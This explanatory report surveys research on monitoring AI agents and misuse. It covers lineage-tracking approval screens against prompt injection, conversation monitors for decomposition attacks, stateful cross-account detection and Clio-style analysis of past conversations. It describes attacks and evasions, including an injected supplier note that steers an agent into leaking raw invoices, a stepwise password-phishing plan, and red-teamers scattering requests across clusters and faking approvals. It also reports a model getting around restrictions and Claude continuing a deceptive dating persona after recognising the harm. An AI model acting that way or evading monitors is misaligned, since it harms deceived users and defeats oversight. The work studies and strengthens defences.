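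Encrypting everything proved impractical, because the encrypted transactions were too large to process. The researchers instead encrypted the names and account numbers and added noise to the transaction data. They compared four arrangements, two of which used federated learning:

| Arrangement | Launderers found | False positives, compared with fixed rules at each institution |
|---|---|---|
| Protected records pooled across all countries | About 75% | About 80% fewer |
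| Protected records pooled within each country, with federated learning between countries | About 70% | Over 75% fewer |
| Protected records pooled within each country only | About 60% | Nearly 80% fewer |
| No pooling, with federated learning between institutions | Between 60% and 70% | About 40% fewer |

Without encryption or noise, pooling records across all countries found about 80% of launderers, so these protections lowered the detection rate by roughly five percentage points. Keeping records separate lowered it by more. Federated learning improved each institution's detection among its own customers, but it often missed the connections between launderers because nobody could follow a payment from one institution to the next. Sharing a model is therefore a poor substitute for sharing records when detecting the harm depends on seeing such connections.

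None of the techniques makes the data anonymous. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that whoever holds the decryption key can identify people in the encrypted records, that outside information can sometimes defeat the noise, and that an attacker may be able to reconstruct records from the changes to a federated model. Hertha took the simpler approach of giving the payment operator very little data, and the scores were still useful to the banks.

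If the quantity is a plain total, companies can share even less by using secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a joint result without revealing the inputs. Aurora did not test these methods. Suppose, for example, that an agent has spent $40,000, $35,000 and $45,000 through three banks, against a limit of $100,000.

1. Each bank splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other banks.
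2. Each bank adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the result.
3. The three announced results add up to $120,000, which is over the limit.

If the banks follow the procedure and share no other information with each other, none of them learns how much the agent spent through either of the other two. Before they start, though, they need a shared identifier to know that all three accounts belong to the same agent or owner.

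## Monitoring the whole trajectory of one agent

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the outside auditor. One supplier's note contains malicious instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction to share only the totals.

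*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a monitor combined with an approval screen. The case happens entirely within one agent's run, so nobody has to link accounts or companies. But a running total would not help, because the harm depends on where the file's contents came from.

### Tracking where a file came from

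The ledger relies on a recorder that the agent cannot alter, rather than on the agent's own account of its work. The recorder logs each tool call as it happens, including its exact arguments, the files involved and the observed effects. The monitor uses these events to build a lineage graph, whose links show which files derive from which others, where the agent copied them and who gained access.

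When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁, …, zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where L(z) is the set of sources from which z descends. An agent that copies the invoice rows into a draft, and then the draft into a report, therefore cannot lose the link to the invoices. The rule is deliberately cautious, since a file inherits sensitive ancestry even if the agent copied nothing sensitive into it.

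Ancestry alone does not settle the invoice case, because a correct file of totals would also descend from the raw invoices. The user's policy can therefore specify which transformations are allowed, as well as which files and recipients. The monitor checks how the agent derived the file and gives one of three verdicts:

- Unknown, if the record of the file's history is incomplete.
- Violation, if the record is complete and the action would break the policy.
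- Allowed, in all other cases.

The separate "unknown" verdict keeps a gap in the log from looking like a clean history.

### What reviewers approved

The monitor can either inform a person or block actions itself, and Hossain and colleagues tested both uses. In the first test, 80 volunteers made 12 approval decisions each, 960 in total. Half of the requests violated the user's policy. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

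| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last two screens contained the same facts. The log listed events chronologically, so the reviewer had to connect them. The ledger connected them in a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, with links to the logged steps. It did not label the request a violation.

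Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and both groups approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such chains too much, and that a diagram or step-by-step derivation might work better.

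Even with the ledger, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. Violations are much rarer in real use, and someone who has just approved a hundred harmless requests may read the next one less carefully. Claude Code's users approve the great majority of permission prompts, so they may already have formed that habit.

### Letting the monitor block actions

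In the second test, the monitor blocked violations and unknowns without asking anyone. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, worked as agents on tasks with and without malicious instructions. The Llama agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 malicious runs (43.3%) without the monitor and in 6 (5.0%) with it. For the Qwen agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. The monitor also stopped some legitimate work, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

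Hossain and colleagues also gave the monitor 120 violating actions to judge. It flagged 107 of them (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. They then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the monitor | Recall on cumulative violations | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 4.2% |
| Without lineage links | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Without the user's policy | 37.5% | 12.5% |
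| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Complete, but with events missing from the log | 63.8% | 6.7% |

A cumulative violation is one that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. Without the accumulated record, the monitor missed four in five such violations. The result without the policy also shows that general warnings about sensitive data are a poor substitute for the user's own restriction.

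When events were missing from the log, the monitor still prevented most of the harm, partly by blocking actions whose history it could not establish. As a result, the Llama agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% when the log was complete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such actions to a person for review, with a note of the missing evidence.

The test was small, with 120 violating actions that were scripted variants of only 24 attacks. The log was complete and trustworthy unless the researchers deliberately removed events. The false-positive rate would also matter more in ordinary use. If one action in 1,000 were a violation, about 1 in 48 alarms would be correct for a monitor with 89.2% recall and a 4.2% false-positive rate.

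### Monitors that reread the conversation

A lineage graph can show that a file came from the invoices, but not why a user is making a series of requests. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless one at a time. For example, a user could steal employees' passwords by asking an agent to find information about the company's staff portal, draft a security notice to employees, open an email account, send the notice and save the replies.

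In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight "sequential monitor" for such attacks. Each time a new request arrives, this AI model rereads the user's requests, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the agent if it crosses a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, who reused the prompts in their own benchmark, Chen Yueh-Han's team tried ten models and found that a small one with a well-designed prompt beat reasoning models and cost much less.

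Pramod and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and compares 17 monitor configurations. It covers prompt injections, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool result such as an email, and decomposition attacks.

One of its main measures is AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful transcript above every harmless one has an AUC of 1. Here, a transcript's score is the highest suspicion score the monitor gave at any point in it.

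All four monitors in the table ran on the same model, Gemma 4 26B. Recall is the highest each monitor achieved with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | AUC, injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 |
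| Suspicious quotes picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 |

Memory helped monitors detect decomposition attacks. On all nine models that ran both versions, the monitor that judged the whole conversation's purpose had a higher AUC than the one that read single messages, by 0.033 to 0.089. The gain was modest because the single-message monitor already caught 78% of the harmful transcripts. Most harmful transcripts therefore probably contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself, so the benchmark only partly tests detection of aggregate harm.

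On the injection part of the benchmark, the monitor that judged the conversation's purpose did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.521. Every transcript in that part contains the malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. The monitor reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it, and gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the maximum score. Asking the monitor about the agent's latest action instead, while still showing it the same conversation, raised the AUC to 0.985.

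### The harm window

AUC and recall measure whether a monitor raises an alarm, but not when. An alarm is too late if the agent has already emailed stolen passwords, and too early if it interrupts the agent at the first message, when the agent has done nothing wrong.

Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a "harm window" in each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the final goal. In the password example, whose messages run from 0 to 71:

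- At message 14, the agent drafts the fake security notice.
- At message 25, it sets out to send the notice to employees, and the window opens.
- It then collects the passwords that come back and logs in to the portal.
- At message 67, it announces that it will mail the stolen data to the attacker.
- At message 68, it sends the data, and the window closes.

A monitor gets credit only if its *first* alarm falls between messages 25 and 68. The next table shows when the four monitors raised their first alarm in decomposition attacks. The researchers set each monitor's threshold in advance on separate harmless transcripts, aiming for a false-positive rate of about 10%.

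| What the monitor judges | In the window | Too early | Too late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Suspicious quotes picked out of the conversation | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. AUC does not measure timing because it uses only the highest score in each transcript, so an alarm at message 1 counts as much as one at message 25. Even with thresholds chosen to give the best timing on the test data itself, the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in only 50% of the attacks.

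The timing problem is less serious than these figures suggest. The monitor that judged the conversation's purpose often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful message. Counting only alarms on the agent's messages raised its best result from 17% to 41%. The researchers also examined 21 early alarms from three monitors. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as drafting the fake notice, two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis. Most companies would want to catch a password theft at the drafting stage. The start of the window is also a matter of judgement. An AI model chose it, and a second model checking 40 transcripts picked exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

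But preparation doesn't always end in harm, because the agent may realise what the user is doing and refuse. To test how monitors handle such refusals, Pramod and colleagues edited copies of the harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful action. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. Monitors that judged the conversation's purpose usually flagged more than 80%. Most of these purpose monitors also gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10, apparently because an agent that declines to help with fraud has to mention fraud.

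*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with a different window, which opens at the first sign of danger, such as a label marking files as critical, and closes just before the step that makes the harm irreversible. Across 1,139 simulated runs, the best of 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped the agent inside the window and named the right kind of risk in 40.7% of runs. It stopped the agent too early in 31.1% and too late in 0.7%. GPT-4o also produced the benchmark's first set of labels, which may have helped its score.

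Early alarms are harder to justify in this benchmark because they come before any sign of danger. Sun and colleagues attribute many of them to words that suggest danger. When they replaced these words with neutral ones, the open-weight models largely lost their ability to intervene in time, while the leading closed models kept it.

Other monitors have the opposite problem and often identify an unsafe run only once it is complete. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to estimate risk from the internal activity of a language model as it reads an agent's run. Training requires only a verdict on each complete run, which takes much less work to obtain than a label for every step. On one benchmark, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B identified 92% of the unsafe runs once they were complete, but raised an alarm before the end in only 41%. Its early detection rate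 ranged from 32% to 62% across four test sets.

### Predicting a violation

Another approach is to estimate what the agent is likely to do next. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) does this with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state. SafetyDrift tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has read passwords is at the elevated level, and if it then irreversibly sends something over the network, it moves to violated and stays there.

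Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances of moving between levels from 285 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent in simulated workplaces. At each step, an agent at the mild level had a 74% chance of staying there, a 13% chance of rising to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. From the elevated level, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. An agent at the mild level can therefore reach a violation within two steps in three ways:

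1. It commits a violation at the first step: 0.13.
2. It stays at mild and then commits a violation: 0.74 × 0.13 ≈ 0.096.
3. It rises to elevated and then commits a violation: 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.009.

The total is about 24%. Repeating the calculation over five steps gives about 46%.

The chance of a violation varied widely by type of task. An agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps in research and communication tasks, such as writing to clients. The chance was between 56% and 67% from any level in data-handling tasks, and below 5% in system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses separate probabilities for each type of task, and raises an alarm when the chance of a violation in the next few steps crosses a threshold.

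In a test on 72 runs, it caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 harmless runs (11.8%). An AI judge that saw one step at a time caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the harmless runs. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised those figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

Knowing only the type of task would have given almost the same result. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical tasks. A monitor that ignored the agent's behaviour and flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%). Tracking the agent's steps may still improve the timing of the alarm, but the test gives little evidence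 that it improves detection.

SafetyDrift's definition of a violation is also crude. It counts an email as a leak if the agent has already read sensitive data, even if the agent removed all of it before writing the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. It may also make the AI judges look worse than they are, since a judge that correctly approved a cleaned-up email would appear to have missed a leak. The Cumulative Consent Ledger is more precise here because it records each file's history separately instead of assigning one risk level to the whole run.

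### The cost of long transcripts

A monitor that judges each message alone reads it once. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads the first message again each time. If a conversation has n messages of m tokens each (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes), the totals are:

- Reading each message once: n × m
- Rereading everything after each message: m × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

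For a conversation of 72 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 7,200 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 262,800, about 37 times as many. For a conversation ten times as long, the totals are 72,000 and about 26 million, a ratio of about 360. Giving a verdict only after the agent's own messages reduces the second total, but that total still grows with roughly the square of the conversation's length.

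Using a smaller model also saves money. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, both monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on decomposition attacks with a 2-billion-parameter model. Small models had more trouble with injections. The AUC of the monitor that judged the agent's latest action fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest. Having the monitor write out its reasoning before answering was usually not worth the expense. With Qwen3.6 27B, the monitor wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, and its AUC fell slightly with all four prompts. With Gemma, the AUC rose by up to 0.036, but the monitor wrote at least 49 times as much text.

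The ledger and SafetyDrift avoid most of this overhead because they store a compact record and update it after each step. The ledger's check took about 24 milliseconds and needed no call to an AI model. Both methods are faster, but they are less flexible because they can use only the kinds of facts their designers chose to record.

Long transcripts can also make a monitor less accurate. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened transcripts of an agent making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave the harmless transcripts higher average suspicion scores than the malicious ones. They propose a two-stage monitor that uses a ledger.

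Not every model has this problem. Xu lengthened transcripts from 2 turns to 64 in a test where monitors could compare two runs and had a rule for doing so. Two of the seven monitors went from near-perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop. A company therefore has to test its monitor on transcripts as long as the ones its agents produce.

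### Reviewing a session or pausing it

OpenAI has used whole-trajectory monitors on its own staff's agents in two ways. One system reviews coding sessions within 30 minutes after they end. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the system had reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing it. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to investigate. The system flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, but the number of incidents that both missed is unknown. Because it reviews sessions only after they end, it cannot stop a harmful action during a session.

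For the long-running model whose access it had paused, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. It has not published a false-positive rate, but it describes the first version as deliberately cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

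An early alarm does much less harm if the monitor pauses the session instead of ending it. If a monitor pauses an agent at the drafting stage and the draft turns out to be a genuine security notice, the user can resume the session with the work intact. The main drawback is delay, which is longer when nobody is watching, so an agent that pauses at midnight may do nothing more until morning.

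## Monitoring across sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads one agent's whole trajectory can still miss harm that a user splits among several agents. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

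The attackers' software gave Claude narrow technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Only their own software tracked the overall plan and collected the results from many sessions.

It is less clear how Anthropic found them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes the investigation as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, and that it then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. So linking sessions probably revealed the extent of the campaign, but it may not have led to the initial detection. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement, Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second,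 which is a warning sign that a more patient attacker would not have given.

### Remembering each user's most suspicious requests

The simplest way to link sessions is to keep a record for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with the Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They wrote difficult biology and computer-security questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer, then had an AI model split them into smaller questions that looked harmless. They did the same with questions on similar topics that models answer freely. A detector had to identify which of the smaller questions came from the refused ones.

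Llama Guard 3, a small open-weight safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on single fragments, only slightly better than chance. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering the full question. Training the classifier on a fifth of the benchmark's own prompts raised its AUC to 0.76 on fragments and 0.89 on jailbreaks, so fragments were still much harder to detect even after it had seen examples of the attack.

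The researchers next judged users instead of single prompts. They first tried a rolling window, which gives the detector a user's latest queries, always fewer than 100. This worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when harmless queries greatly outnumbered harmful ones, because the harmless queries pushed earlier evidence out of the window and diluted what remained.

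Their second method keeps the 30 queries with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are. The benefit is easy to estimate if the scores follow normal distributions like those in the higher-criticism example. An AUC of 0.76 then means that a harmful query scores about one standard deviation higher than a harmless one on average. For a user who has sent 400 queries, with the harmful ones spread evenly, the expected numbers are:

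| Harmful queries among the 400 | Harmful queries among the latest 30 | Harmful queries among the 30 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 27 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

In the benchmark, a model then read the stored queries together and judged the user. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users, but with the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Collecting the queries evidently helps little unless the judge can identify what they have in common.

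Dilution still increased false positives considerably for every detector in the test, apparently because a heavily diluted record closely resembles an innocent user's. In the last row of the table, where only four of the 400 queries are harmful, the record contains about one harmful query and 29 harmless ones that happen to look suspicious.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Its detector tracks which relevant capabilities a user has gained over time and across conversations, and collects the evidence in a small bundle under that user's ID.

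Both methods need a stable identity for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that switching accounts takes time and money and can create a visible pattern. But a well-funded attacker can afford many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network of resellers that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

### Linking accounts as requests arrive

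Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed a monitor that doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person. It groups requests by what they are about, in five steps:

1. Score. A standard monitor reads the new request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Embed. A second model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
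3. Assign. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of related conversations. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Accumulate. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, from whatever accounts they came, and removes duplicates.
5. Escalate. If a cluster has gathered enough evidence, or the new request is suspicious by itself but not enough to refuse outright, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together. It then allows or refuses the new request.

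The monitor compares the embedding e of the new request with the centres c₁, …, c_M of the M clusters. It finds the cluster j with the largest similarity ⟨e, cⱼ⟩ and opens a new cluster if that similarity is below a threshold τ. A cluster qualifies for review when its k highest scores add up to more than a second threshold and each exceeds a minimum.

Suppose a provider refuses any request that scores 0.8 or more, and reviews a cluster once it contains three scores of at least 0.3 with a total above 1.2. Three accounts each send a request that scores 0.45. The standard monitor would allow all three, but if they are in the same cluster, their total of 1.35 triggers a review. The reviewing model is instructed to treat matching evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one.

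Clustering conversations makes monitoring fast enough for live traffic. Checking every pair among 100,000 stored conversations takes about five billion comparisons, too many to repeat for each request. If those conversations form 1,000 clusters, the monitor needs 1,000 comparisons to assign a new conversation to a cluster.

For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to the standard monitor's. The others waited longer, mainly because a language model had to read the related sessions.

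### Results on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack that distributed cybersecurity exercises across separate accounts. A standard monitor with a modest false-positive rate caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed attacks. The researchers then hid distributed attacks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations and compared the standard monitor with the new one. Both used the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

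A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses something.

| Harmless traffic relative to harmful | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
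| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor caught 85% of campaigns with fewer than half as many false positives as the standard one. It also tended to catch them earlier. In the slowest 1% of cases, attackers took at least 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught fewer campaigns.

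These are useful gains, but both monitors would refuse far too many harmless conversations on a real platform. Out of a million harmless conversations, the stateful monitor would interrupt about 43,000 at a false-positive rate of 4.30% and about 14,700 at 1.47%. A provider would probably need a much stricter threshold than any in the table, and the test doesn't show how many campaigns the monitor would then catch.

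More harmless traffic also makes the problem harder. Catching about 85% of campaigns required a false-positive rate of roughly 3% when there was 10 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, and 4.30% when there was 100 times as much. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. One likely reason is that each cluster then contains more harmless requests that happen to look suspicious, which leaves less room for the attacker's requests in the limited evidence that the reviewing model reads. Large providers handle millions of conversations, so harmful ones could be much rarer than 1 in 100.

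The simulation may also be too easy because its harmless conversations came mainly from collections of coding and web tasks. Real traffic includes professionals who test their clients' security, and their requests resemble an attacker's. The researchers treated security exercises as forbidden for the experiment, and they warn in the reviewing model's instructions that this policy can block legitimate defensive work.

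### Two months of adversarial testing

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally could not. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs, and found two main weaknesses.

First, superficial changes in wording could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster gathered enough evidence to be reviewed promptly. The researchers changed the monitor to consider related clusters together. Second, ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused many false alarms. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the entries by how suspicious they are and shows the reviewing model only the highest-ranked ones.

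Testing also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor could detect jailbreak attempts it had not been designed to catch, because people who try to jailbreak a model often reuse variants of the same prompt, even after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped at first, but the effect levelled off after a few thousand tokens.

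The monitor also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals or classifier results. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### Clio and other analyses of past conversations

Providers can also look for patterns after the event, when speed matters less. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to summarise how people use Claude. An AI model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and the system groups similar descriptions. Another model writes a title and summary for each group, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

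Using Clio, Anthropic's safety staff found a large group of conversations in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The company investigated the accounts, concluded that they were an automated network producing spam, and removed them. Clio also helped Anthropic find people reselling access to Claude.

The analysts did not have to specify these patterns in advance, which is an advantage over a detector trained for one kind of attack. The method also helped them find errors in other safeguards. For example, Anthropic's classifiers often mistook the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters for harmful content.

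But Clio depends on repetition. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can miss harm divided subtly between requests to different models. Clio could also put the parts of one attack in several unrelated groups if they don't look alike.

Anthropic has since found much larger coordinated networks. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mainly to train their own models. A typical prompt might only ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but the pattern became clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

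The accounts' behaviour provided evidence that was missing from the prompts. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used network addresses and other technical data to trace the campaigns to particular companies. Statistical tests often failed in Khilar's simulations of similar campaigns, where each account looked ordinary on its own. A provider can also connect such accounts through shared infrastructure if the attackers don't hide it.

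Banning accounts one by one often isn't enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole network.

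Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that three outside research groups had used it in a pilot, each studying about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages. Some categories revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, and the company passes such findings to its safety team.

The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that the error is hard to notice when nobody is allowed to read the originals. The outside groups first tested their questions on a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

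### Privacy and the need to identify accounts

For ordinary research, Clio tells its models to leave out private information, discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and has another model check the summaries. These precautions reduce the risk but don't guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic conversations they targeted. Auditors for Anthropic's pilot had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider this kind of attack.

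*Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee says that for every possible output,

Pr(output with a given conversation included) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output with it left out),

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, for example, including one conversation can make an output at most about 11% more likely. Google has used Urania to study what people ask its Nano Banana image models to do, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes.

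A system like this could still reveal a large campaign, because the guarantee limits the influence of each conversation, and a thousand similar ones can have a much larger effect together. But the provider could not reliably use it to identify which accounts took part. To stop them, someone would have to go back to less protected data.

Anthropic made this trade-off explicitly. For safety investigations, it turned off Clio's minimum group sizes and its final privacy check, and allowed a small number of authorised staff to link the results to accounts. The privacy protections in Anthropic's published usage studies therefore do not all apply to its safety monitoring. The online monitor is even more intrusive because a model reads extracts from other people's conversations to decide whether to allow a request.

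Clio excludes organisations that have agreements under which Anthropic does not retain their data. These agreements protect confidential work but leave gaps in monitoring. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that researchers linked to adversarial states had abused such agreements.

### Innocent users in a suspicious group

Suppose 200 students are all assigned to find a flaw in a practice website. Their requests would be similar, mildly suspicious and spread across 200 accounts, much like the evidence the online monitor collects from an attack. The reviewing model might identify the requests as a class exercise, but only if some of the extracts mention it.

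The consequences for users depend on how the provider responds. The online monitor refuses one request at a time, so a student could lose an answer but keep the account. Tamkin and colleagues thought automatically banning everyone in a Clio group was too risky, because the group could include people who had broken no rules. Anthropic's staff instead reviewed suspicious groups before acting.

Evidence based on shared infrastructure can also implicate innocent people. Some resellers mix attackers' traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic also found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Banning the accounts may have been justified, but the content of those requests is weak evidence of what the customers knew or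 intended.

When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, it can require users to verify their identity instead of banning them immediately. This gives legitimate users a way to keep their accounts, but they must give up some privacy because their activity resembled abuse.

### Activity split between providers

A provider cannot monitor what its users do with another provider's models. Anthropic encountered this problem with a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people on apps that advertised their members as fully human. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model produced the profile pictures.

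The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app. Anthropic says that the deception and the way the studio made money were "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but kept playing its role. The providers of the other models would have seen even less, since requests to suggest a short reply or edit a portrait are common.

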